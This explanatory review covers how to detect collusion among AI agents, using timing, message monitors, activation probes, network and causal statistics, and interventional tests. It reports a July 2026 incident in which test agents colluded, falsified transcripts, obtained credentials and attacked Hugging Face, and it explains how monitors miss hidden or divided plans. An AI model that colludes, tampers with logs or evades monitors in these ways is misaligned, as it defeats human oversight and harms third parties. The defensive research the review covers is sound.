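The main part of Li's study uses timing for a different purpose, to separate agents acting on their own from agents steered by a person. The software behind Moltbook's agents wakes each one on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone will post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post will make the intervals irregular. He measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 6, 6 and 12 minutes followed by 15.6 hours has the same average gap but scores more than 1.5.

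Li could score only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors, because the other 82% had posted fewer than five times. He classed 15.3% of the scored authors as autonomous (a score below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), and left the rest unclassified.

No one had reliable labels for checking these classes, so Li tested them using the aftermath of a security breach. The breach took Moltbook offline and forced it to reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with attentive owners came back first, as expected if the measure works.

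The test is clever, but Li's account of it is inconsistent. He says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but his start and end times are about 68 hours apart. He also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose sharply to 47.9% in the days after the restart. His explanation, that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and returned before their owners did, contradicts the reasoning behind the test. The classes have little other support, since they had no measurable relation to promotional language or to the characteristics of the agents' owners.

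Even if the classes are right, they do not separate coordinated agents from independent ones. Thousands of agents post every four hours because they run on the same software. Agents may also behave alike because they have the same owner, which timing alone can't rule out. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

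The shutdown suggests a better test for coordination, an accidental version of the private store. If a shared file store fails while the agents' tasks continue, and the agents then stop behaving alike, they probably had some influence on one another through the store.

### Real campaigns and the proposals in *Science*

The most direct evidence that observers can find hidden groups comes from human influence campaigns. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), by researchers at Clemson University, describes a method that needs no labelled examples of past campaigns. It looks for groups of accounts that share characteristics and push similar narratives, and it can process millions of accounts. The researchers tested it on five real Twitter operations from three countries, covering four topics.

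The researchers scored the method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. It summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation, and recall, the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds. The method scored 76 to 580 times as high as a naive baseline, but such large factors can still mean a low score, because random guessing scores about as much as the share of accounts that belong to the operation. If that share were 1 in 1,000, the method's scores would range from 0.076 to 0.58. It is more useful to compare the method with either kind of evidence alone. Combining the two raised the score by a factor of 1.3 to 4.8, which brought it close to that of a method trained on labelled examples. The combined method also worked when the operation made up a tiny share of accounts and when the researchers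 could see only a small part of the discussion.

This is good evidence that combining weak signals works on real campaigns. But the journal received the article in April 2024, so the operations are older than today's AI agents. An operator who can easily give each agent its own history, character and angle on a topic could weaken both signals the method combines.

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues call for continuous detection. They suggest that regulators could require platforms to scan live traffic for improbable patterns of coordination and to open their detectors to public audit. They do not expect platforms to do this voluntarily, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The detectors would look for accounts acting together, so platforms would not have to judge whether posts are true.

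Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide posts very likely to come from a swarm. Platforms would have to disclose when they flag an account and let its owner contest mistakes. Stronger proof of identity, including forms that let people stay anonymous, would make fake accounts more expensive. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence from researchers and civil society groups.

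The article is a policy paper and reports no test of these measures. It cites 2021 work by Pacheco and colleagues for the claim that detectors can find improbable coordination, but operators had nothing like current agents then. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements, and they warn that hostile agents could corrupt the shields by reporting opponents' posts and approving their own. The article's stated aim is to make manipulation riskier and more expensive, which is more realistic than preventing it.

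They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms, because defenders cannot see how real ones make decisions. This proposal has somewhat more support. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues produced measurable traces of coordination, and *TeleTwin* is meant to provide a test in which researchers know the right answers. A detector that passes would still be untested against tactics the simulated agents never tried.

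### How many alarms are right?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when coordination is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents coordinate, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of coordinating agents and the rate of false alarms.

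| Coordinating agents among 10,000 | Independent agents wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

The problem is far worse for a detector that judges pairs. If all 100 coordinating agents work with one another, they form 4,950 of almost 50 million pairs. With the same error rates, the detector would correctly flag 4,455 pairs and wrongly flag about a million, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be correct. The standard method therefore needs such a strict threshold and then looks for dense groups.

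Looking for groups removes false alarms only if the false alarms are scattered, but a common cause tends to make many agents behave alike at once. If a popular website fails and hundreds of copies of one model retry at the same intervals, they will form a dense group in the co-action network without having influenced one another. A false-alarm rate that averages 2% over a month may therefore be close to zero on most days and very high on a few.

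One response is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then set the detector to match. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, does this with a detector that combines several signals, including timing and the tools agents use. A stricter setting will usually miss more coordination, though. Ghanem also argues that an observer without access to the agents' internals can do no better than chance if the agents pass information to one another slowly enough through their visible behaviour.

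Coordinating agents are rarest at the start, when an alarm would be most useful, so a larger share of alarms are false then. Suppose the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate had monitored OpenAI's tests in July 2026, with 20,000 agents running. Three hours after the first message on the main board, when 53 agents had posted, about 11% of its alarms would have been correct. That share would have risen to about 74% once 1,200 agents had joined, but the attack on Hugging Face had already taken place by then.

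## How reliable are monitors that read agents' messages, reasoning or internal states?

A developer that runs its own agents can give a monitor the agents' messages, their tool calls (actions taken through software, such as running a command), the reasoning they write before acting, and their activations (the numbers inside a model as it runs). The developer therefore doesn't have to rely on timing and targets.

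### Messages and tool calls

A common monitor is a second language model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely each agent is to be secretly working with others. Another kind, which needs less computation, classifies agents by their word counts after being trained on labelled examples of honest and colluding agents. Either would have had many relevant messages to analyze in July 2026, when most messages on the board were about ways to cheat.

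These monitors can find only what agents write down, and colluders may write nothing suspicious where the monitor can read it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to promote the wrong option. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote.

A monitor can also check actions before they happen. OpenAI offers a mode in its coding product in which another model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. The review adds a delay and the cost of running a second model, and it covers only the calls that trigger it.

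Agents may also falsify records of their actions. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to alter these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified entries in some of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, though all were small and obvious tests. The two statements may concern different runs or different copies of the logs. Either way, a monitor is safer with a record that agents cannot write to.

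### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can search this text for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round a restriction, and so detect an intention before the model acts on it. The agents in July were often explicit about their intentions. METR found that at least 20% of those it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They seemed uninterested in changing their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

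Reading agents' reasoning helps only if someone monitors the runs where trouble starts, and OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its staff's programming agents. A model may also omit something that affected its choice from its written reasoning. The length of transcripts is another problem, since many of those from July ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

A monitor that raises many false alarms can also repeatedly stop legitimate work. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and its most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity as a precaution.

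### What collusion probes detect

An agent's activations could reveal something it never writes. A probe is a small classifier, trained on activations from labelled examples, that then scores each new message. Scoring takes little compute once the model has run, but the monitor needs access to the internals of every agent's model.

Two published monitors performed very well, but in tests that a detector could pass by recognising an instruction to collude, whatever the agent decided to do. NARCBench, by Rose and colleagues, uses a probe, and AcMAS, by Xu and colleagues, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. In both tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had.

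Mohsin and Rahman built a test to separate the two. Three to eight agents, all running on the Qwen3-14B model, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents were secretly instructed to steer the group towards the other option. When there were several of these colluders, they also had a private channel. In 412 of these runs, every colluder voted as instructed.

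The researchers compared them with 1,900 honest runs. In 700 of these, no agent had an extra instruction. In 600, some agents had a private channel and used it honestly. In 300, some agents received the same collusion instruction with an added note that they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse. In the other 300, there was open pressure towards the unsupported option. Half of these runs had members who could state their preference, and the other half had a public notice about costs. The researchers always tested a probe on scenarios and wordings absent from its training.

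Studies of these monitors report many results as AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also report the share of attempts a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest runs.

The first pitfall the researchers found is scoring a run after the vote. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990, because they also use the vote to define success. Before the vote, the rule catches nothing. The AUROC of language models that read the public conversation drops from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it.

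The second pitfall is that a monitor may detect that an agent received an extra instruction, not that it is colluding. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from agents that had received the instruction to collude and refused it (0.46). The researchers' reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

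They then trained a stronger probe on examples that included the refusers and the other honest groups. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and recomputed the activations. The same test gave 0.75 on a second task, reviewing software changes, and 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. Part of the fall could be because the edited text was unlike the probe's training examples. But the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which instructed colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

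The third pitfall is in comparing the probe with monitors that read text. To estimate how much the public discussion could reveal, the researchers had a model label the position each agent argued for in every round, then trained a classifier on the labels. It caught 5% of attempts, so the probe does much better mostly because it has evidence that the public discussion lacks. The researchers treat this 5% as an upper bound for monitors that read the public discussion, but their own text monitors did better, presumably by using cues such as tone.

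| Monitor, before the vote | Evidence | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled public positions | Messages | 5% | 0.68 |
| Word counts | Messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Best language-model judge | Messages | 25% | 0.67 |
| NARCBench's method, retrained | Activations | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers | Activations | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on free choices | Activations | 45% | 0.91 |

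The last row is for a probe trained to detect the decision to collude rather than the instruction to do so. In 900 further runs, agents received the collusion instruction and could choose whether to follow it. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The probe couldn't rely on the instruction to tell them apart, since they had all received it. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction from the text, so activations contain some information about the decision. But the probe's best version caught only 45% of attempts, and giving it more examples of agents that joined did not help. If one committee in a hundred colluded, about 31% of that version's alarms would be correct.

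Detecting an instruction can still be useful when an outsider has slipped it into an agent's input and the monitor can't see it. The researchers also tested agents that had no such instruction but had been trained on the replies of earlier colluders. These agents voted for the wrong option 96% of the time. The stronger probe distinguished them from agents trained on honest replies (0.995), even in messages written before any of them had publicly argued for that option. But at its usual threshold, the probe also flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to traces of the colluders' style instead of their goal.

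These results don't show that probes would detect collusion that agents start on their own. On another research team's recordings of agents that had begun colluding openly without instructions, the probe performed at chance (0.50), while a simple word-count classifier scored 0.89. The July group resembled those agents more than it did the secret committees, so simple monitoring of its messages might have worked better than a probe.

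Thresholds also become less reliable when conditions change. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on one task produced rates of 2.5% and 4% when the researchers moved probes between the two tasks. Telling all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states cut detection from 87% to 71%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

### Plans spread across many agents

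Even a monitor that scores each agent well can miss a plan divided among many agents. In July, one agent risked its own task to test something for the others. Judged alone, it looks like an agent that broke its environment by mistake. Its purpose becomes clear only from the earlier request and the other agents' use of the result. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which an attack divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

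A team is easier to detect if the monitor already knows which agents belong to it. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, and the five agents in a team each score 1.5 standard deviations above average. About one honest agent in 15 scores that high, so none of the five stands out individually. If the monitor already knows they form a team, it can test their average score, which five independent honest agents would reach only about once in 2,500 times. But if it can pick any five agents from a population of 100, the five highest honest scores will average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the real team's average of 1.5 won't stand out.

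Statisticians use scan statistics to find a group of unknown size. These search all possible groups for the one that stands out most, adjusting for the size of each. Mohsin and Rahman applied one to their probe scores, and before the vote it identified exactly the right agents without being given their number. However, the scores mostly reflected which agents had received the instruction, so the list of identified agents did too.

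Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for groups in the relations between agents' internal states. They begin with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. Two fair coins each have one bit of entropy. If they always match, the pair also has one bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they are independent, the pair has two bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

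The researchers compute this for every pair of agents, which gives a network with weighted connections. They then divide the agents into two groups by minimising the normalised cut, which is the total weight of connections between the groups divided by the sum of one group's agents' connection weights, plus the same weight divided by the other group's sum. Minimising the weight between the groups alone would often just cut off one weakly connected agent. Suppose four agents form two pairs, with a weight of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between any two agents in different pairs. Each agent's connections total 1, so separating the pairs gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, while isolating one agent gives 1/1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. The method therefore separates the pairs.

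Checking every possible division of a large population is impractical, so a standard calculation approximates the best split by giving each agent a positive or negative number and grouping agents by sign. Repeating the calculation within each group finds smaller groups. The method always produces a split, so an investigator must also check that connections within the groups are clearly stronger than those between them.

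Berg and colleagues first tried this on 12 small neural networks that earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of their group. The networks formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. The first split kept the groups intact in four of five runs, and the later splits found all six pairs every time. When two networks swapped groups, their rewards soon recovered, but the split still showed the new membership.

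For comparison, the researchers separately trained 12 networks, each to imitate its group's fixed rule. Networks in the same group agreed 98.4% of the time without any contact, and a method that grouped them by behaviour wrongly identified three coalitions. The internal-state method found none, because connections inside the two groups it produced were only 1.01 times as strong as those between them. It avoided the false alarm only because the researchers gave each network different random inputs during measurement, and the false groups reappeared when the networks shared inputs.

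This is a serious problem for the positive results. In the first experiment, each network's input included a target, which was the same for all members of a group. The networks exchanged no messages, and the paper describes their internal states as depending only on their inputs and trained weights. The dependence measured between group members must therefore have come from their shared target, a common cause. The swap also changed those inputs. The experiments show that the method can recover groups with shared inputs, but not that it can detect influence between agents.

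The language-model test is even less like a population of agents. The researchers gave one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, descriptions of four people in two teams and treated the activations at each name as an "agent". The method recovered the teams in all five repetitions. When the stated teams conflicted with who worked with whom, the method's groups matched the stated teams. Berg and colleagues propose the method as a way to choose groups for closer inspection and do not claim that it can detect collusion by itself.

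### Tracking a population over time

Groups may be easier to notice when they change. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) describes a method for monitors that can question agents but can't look inside them. The monitor asks every agent the same questions on several dates, repeating each question because answers vary. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the monitor averages the lists from repeated answers.

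The distance between two agents is the overall difference between their average answers to all the questions. The monitor measures this distance between all agents across all dates, including between one agent's earlier and later answers. It then plots each agent on each date as a point in a space of a few dimensions, preserving the distances as well as possible. How far an agent moves between dates roughly reflects how much its answers have changed.

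Some of an agent's movement between two dates is random, so the monitor tests whether the move was unusually large. For one agent, it mixes the agent's answers from both dates, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the distance between the sets. It repeats this many times and compares the real move with the results. For a group, it randomly swaps the earlier and later positions of individual members and checks whether the real difference between the two dates is larger than the differences after swapping. The group test takes far less computation than testing every member.

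In simulations, the individual test detected changes almost as well as a method that was given the hidden structure of the data. With a threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms, the test flagged 5 to 10% of unchanged agents. A variant brought this close to 5% but missed slightly more real changes. The group test's false alarm rate stayed at about 5%.

The researchers also built 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a language model with access to one politician's tweets up to a given date. They asked the models about public health, general politics and sweets on 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. On public health, the largest shifts between dates clustered around the first two years of COVID-19 (a rank correlation of 0.51, p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant for general politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and absent for sweets (0.01). The difference between health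 and politics is uncertain because there were only 13 intervals between dates.

The simulated politicians changed because an outside event changed their stores of tweets. The method detected that many agents had shifted at the same time, but it can't show whether they influenced one another. It also depends on asking relevant questions, since questions about sweets would not have revealed the shift. Collecting roughly 10 million responses took about 126 hours on a high-end AI chip.

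*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) turns this into a running alarm. The method summarises the population as one number at each step and raises an alarm when that number moves too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. In the paper's simulation, five agents learned from one another, and the correct answers to some questions changed over time. With a fixed reference period, the alarm went off repeatedly because the agents were learning. A moving reference period of the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms and still detected an agent that suddenly began giving false answers.

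Any lasting change eventually becomes part of the moving reference and counts as normal. The alarm can therefore detect a sudden shift only until it fills the reference period, and may never detect a gradual one. In the simulation, the alarm largely missed a gradual change that left the other agents less accurate. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces a trade-off between tolerating learning and noticing slow harm, but they prove it only for their own kind of alarm, under assumptions that their simulation does not fully meet. The alarm also monitors the population as a whole, so it doesn't identify the agents responsible.

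### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

The July investigation tested whether AI can read records that are too long for people. METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, often in large teams that divided the work among themselves. The investigation took $400,000 worth of model use, or about $300 per transcript, although the total also covered analysing the board and repeated passes over the same material. METR believes it could not have done a similar investigation in six days without these agents.

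The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but short passages made little sense without long stretches of context, so they often had to trust the agents' conclusions. They missed several errors and poor judgements for some time, and expect that others remain. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

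Bias in Sol's summaries is harder to check than error. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their coordination more impressive, than it was. Sol had also taken part in the events. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have detected a lie. A second model that had not taken part would have been a useful check, though two models may make similar mistakes.

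METR's most reliable results are those that people could verify directly, such as tracing a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Its accounts of motive depended more on Sol's judgement. METR also knew that an attack had happened and roughly when. Without that knowledge, a monitor working in real time would have to find the relevant transcripts among tens of thousands.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have caught the July group?

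OpenAI argues that they would. It switched off or left out several production safeguards during the tests, and makes separate claims about what each would have done.

The company says its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' responses as unsafe. But every agent's task in the test was to attack software, so the filters would not have distinguished the agents that coordinated from the many that only did the task. The company also reports that using its production instructions and software can reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 99%. That result concerns prevention and provides little evidence of how well a monitor detects a group.

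OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the model that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. It also says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The second claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, knowing what had happened, and its report gives neither the number of transcripts tested nor the false alarm rate.

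No independent test supports these claims, which were outside the scope of METR's investigation. Even an earlier alert would have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the run, and responders did not stop it after the 27 June alarm.

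## How can an observer work out who influences whom?

After an alarm, responders need to know how many agents are involved, which of them influence which others, and whose position in the group matters most. Identifying the agents is a sensible first step, because an observer who misses an agent also misses all its links, which distorts any ranking of positions.

### How many agents are there?

An observer rarely catches every member of a group, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If two detectors flag n₁ and n₂ agents, and m agents are on both lists, the estimated size of the group is

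N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For example, one detector flags 200 agents, another flags 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second detector has caught 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If it catches the same share of the whole group, the group has about 1,000 agents. The two lists contain only 320 different agents, so about 680 would have escaped both. The overlap varies by chance, which gives the estimate of 1,000 a standard error of about 150, so the group's true size could easily be 700 or 1,300.

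The formula assumes that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption often fails because detectors catch the same conspicuous agents. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are not. One detector catches 60% of the conspicuous agents and 10% of the others, 200 in all. A second catches 50% and 6.25%, 150 in all. The expected overlap is 65 agents, compared with 30 if the lists were independent, so the formula gives about 460 members, less than half the true number.

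Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If ten of the 30 shared agents used a different name on each list, the observer would find only 20 matches and estimate 1,500. False alarms that appear on only one list also raise the estimate, because they lengthen that list without adding to the overlap.

The two lists must also cover the same population. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts from the July 2026 incident that contained signs of intrusion, and later 1,196 that mentioned the message board. Together they made up about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 180 were in both sets. The formula then gives a total of about 1,900, which would mean nearly a third were still missing. A direct check found almost nothing missing. The estimate was probably too high because some transcripts in the first set came from agents that had never used the board, so they could not have appeared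 in the second.

### Tracing messages to their authors

For the direct check, METR and Redwood Research sampled what the agents had written. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For about six more, it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's environment had wiped that stretch. It could not find an author for one message. (The published categories add up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.)

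METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is probably right, but the sample had one failure in 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 94.6%. The sample alone therefore supports a slightly weaker claim.

The same check had shown how incomplete the earlier set was. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and could trace only three to their authors in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced 25%, which is probably slightly too low because the search missed some matches. A low figure can therefore result from a poor search as well as from missing records, and 15 messages were too few for a precise estimate.

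Tracing also measures the share of messages covered, not the share of agents. An agent that reads a board without posting never appears in the sample, and METR's timeline of the incident includes such agents. The check is also limited to the board the messages came from. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through its software repository. METR finds that figure consistent with its own evidence but did not investigate it carefully.

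### Reading links from messages

Once an observer knows which agents are in the group, the most direct evidence of influence is a message from one to another. If the agents communicate through a shared medium, a log may record who wrote each entry but not who read it. Even a record of reads can mislead, because an agent that opens a list of a thousand messages may notice only one.

To identify the messages that mattered to their readers, METR had a model go through every transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and reacted to. Matching reads with writes gave directed links from writers to readers. The model also scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. This comes much closer to a map of influence than a count of messages does, though the scores depend on the model's judgement.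 The method also found about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the agents really sent, because it included failed attempts to post and some duplicates.

Influence can also pass through intermediaries. METR believes the board's founder started the search for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 9 July, when it wanted access to a restricted dataset and asked the board for help. About 26 hours later, a different agent found working credentials. In its reasoning, this agent noted that it had to report to a third agent, so METR infers that the third agent had given it the job. An investigator who looked only for messages between the founder and the agent that found the credentials could have missed the connection.

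To work out which of two linked agents influenced the other, an observer needs to know the order of events. When METR tested its reconstructed times against about 139,000 known ones, the median error was 12 seconds. If an agent acts ten seconds after a message appears, an error of that size can make the action seem to come before the message that prompted it. If a transcript shows the agent reading the message before acting, the observer can establish the order without timestamps.

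### Recovering the layout of a designed team

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out how a team of agents was organised from the team's messages. It is mainly meant to help developers diagnose why a team failed when they have its records but no description of its structure. The program distinguishes four layouts: layered, where work passes along a chain; centralised, where one agent directs the others; decentralised, where peers deal with one another directly; and a shared message pool, where all agents read and write in one place.

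The program replaces the agents' names with placeholders and selects about 4,000 tokens of evidence from the record. A language model then lists up to 24 relations, such as one agent controlling another or reading what the other left in the pool, and cites a passage for each. Fixed rules check that the passages support the relations. Finally, a model and further rules assign one of the four labels or abstain.

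The program labelled 93.8% of 851 published records correctly. But these records came from three software frameworks, each with only one layout, so the program might have recognised a framework's style of record instead of the team's organisation. Liu and colleagues therefore built all four layouts in a single framework and tested the program on 408 new records. It labelled 76.5% correctly, where guessing would be expected to get 25%.

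| Layout | Correct on published records | Correct in the single framework |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| Centralised | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Decentralised | none in the set | 72.5% |
| Shared message pool | 99.3% | 56.9% |

Accuracy on shared pools fell from 99.3% to 56.9%, which suggests that clues from the framework had helped a great deal in the first test. The two tests used different models to read the records, but this probably does not explain the fall, since the first test's model did about as well as the second's on 40 of the new records (77.5%). The program declined to label 18 of the 102 shared pools, which counted as failures, and labelled 69% of the rest correctly.

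These results are encouraging for small, designed teams, but they provide little evidence about a group like the one in July. A limit of 24 relations would leave out nearly all the links among 1,200 agents. That group also combined a shared pool with coordinators and direct exchanges between peers, so no single label would fit it. Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from each team's design, not from what its agents did, and a correct label doesn't show that every link behind it is correct.

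### Inferring links from timing

An observer who can't see the agents' messages may still have a time series for each agent, recording when it acted. Economists have a standard way to look for influence between two time series, named after Clive Granger. Under the formal definition in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), series A Granger-causes series B if removing A's past from everything known so far changes the probabilities for B's future. This means that A's past helps to predict B in a way that nothing else on record could replace.

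In a simple example, agent A tosses a fair coin each minute and posts a note if it lands heads. One minute later, agent B copies A's choice to post or stay silent 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. An observer who knows only B's past can predict B's next action correctly half the time. Adding A's past raises this to 90%, so A Granger-causes B. B does not Granger-cause A, because B's past doesn't help to predict A's next coin toss.

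Transfer entropy measures the same kind of improvement in bits. It uses entropy, H, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives its simplest form, which looks back one step:

T(A→B) = H(B's next action | B's last action) − H(B's next action | B's last action and A's last action)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the first term is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The second is about 0.47 bits, because B's occasional departures still leave some doubt. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore about 0.53 bits, and from B to A it is zero. Unlike common tests for Granger causality, transfer entropy does not assume that effects are linear, but it usually takes more data to estimate.

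Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* because a simpler measure, the mutual information between A's past and B's future, cannot separate exchanged information from shared history and inputs. If two agents both post every other minute on a fixed schedule, each one's past perfectly predicts the other's next action, so this mutual information is one bit. Transfer entropy is zero because B's own past already predicts what B will do.

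*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) extends the idea to text. A language model predicts what one speaker says next, first with access to everyone's earlier words and then with one other speaker's earlier words blocked. The measure is how much worse the prediction becomes. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. It was higher from persuader to listener in 98% of the conversations.

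The method identified the leading speaker well, but it measures how well one person's words predict another's, not whether anyone changed their mind. When persuaders told personal stories, the measure fell, and Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean the stories were less persuasive. They tested the method only on these conversations, synthetic two-person dialogues and therapy sessions, so its accuracy in a large population of AI agents is unknown.

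### How false links arise

Suppose a third agent, C, tosses the coin instead. A copies C after one minute and B copies C after two. A's latest action now predicts B's next one perfectly, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, although neither has influenced the other. An observer who has C's record can measure how much A's past improves the prediction of B once C's past is known, which here is zero. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) calls this measure conditional transfer entropy, and the simple two-agent version "apparent" transfer entropy.

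If C is hidden, no calculation on the records of A and B alone can remove the error. A common cause that isn't an agent causes the same error. If a news site sends updates to A a minute before it sends them to B, A will appear to lead B. Granger's definition avoids the problem by referring to everything known so far, but a real test can use only what the observer recorded.

An observer who looks at only two agents at a time can also miss real influence. Suppose A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to post, and C posts only if exactly one of them has just posted. Neither A's action nor B's helps predict C's on its own, but together they predict it perfectly. Goodall and colleagues call this kind of influence synergistic. An observer could in principle search for it by testing combinations of agents, but 1,200 agents form about 287 million groups of three.

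At that scale, even testing pairs produces too many false links. There are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would report about 36,000 links if none existed. If there were 6,000 real links and the test found 80% of them, only about 12% of the links it reported would be real. Keeping the chance of even one false link below 5% with a standard correction would mean accepting only results that would arise by chance less than once in 14 million tests.

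Stricter thresholds protect only against links that appear by chance. In the example with a hidden C, the false link between A and B is a real statistical pattern, and a longer record makes it look more convincing. It therefore helps to reduce the number of candidate links before testing. If logs show that each of 1,200 agents read entries from about 20 others, the observer has about 24,000 directed links to test instead of 1,438,800. This also removes many false links that come from common causes, because the observer doesn't test pairs of agents with no channel between them.

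*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that, even with these precautions, transfer entropy measures a correlation in observed behaviour rather than a direct effect. Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal inference, has similarly objected that Granger causality can show that one event helps predict another, but not what would happen if somebody intervened.

### Changing one agent's input

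An observer who controls some of an agent's inputs can test for influence by changing them at random. Suppose the observer suspects that agent A influences agent B. They randomly choose 50 of the next 100 minutes and give A one extra, harmless document in each. B queries a database after 30 of those minutes but after only 15 of the others. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such trials. A news event or a hidden third agent is also unlikely to explain it, because neither could have affected which minutes were chosen.

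The change has to reach only A, and it should be small enough not to disrupt legitimate work. An agent that notices the test may behave differently, which would make the result weaker evidence of how it normally acts.

One such trial can test every other agent at once. With a 5% false-positive rate, changing A's input and watching 1,199 others would produce about 60 false links. A second trial with a new random selection would leave about three of them, and a third would probably leave none. Repeating a purely observational test protects less, because a common cause can produce the same false link each time.

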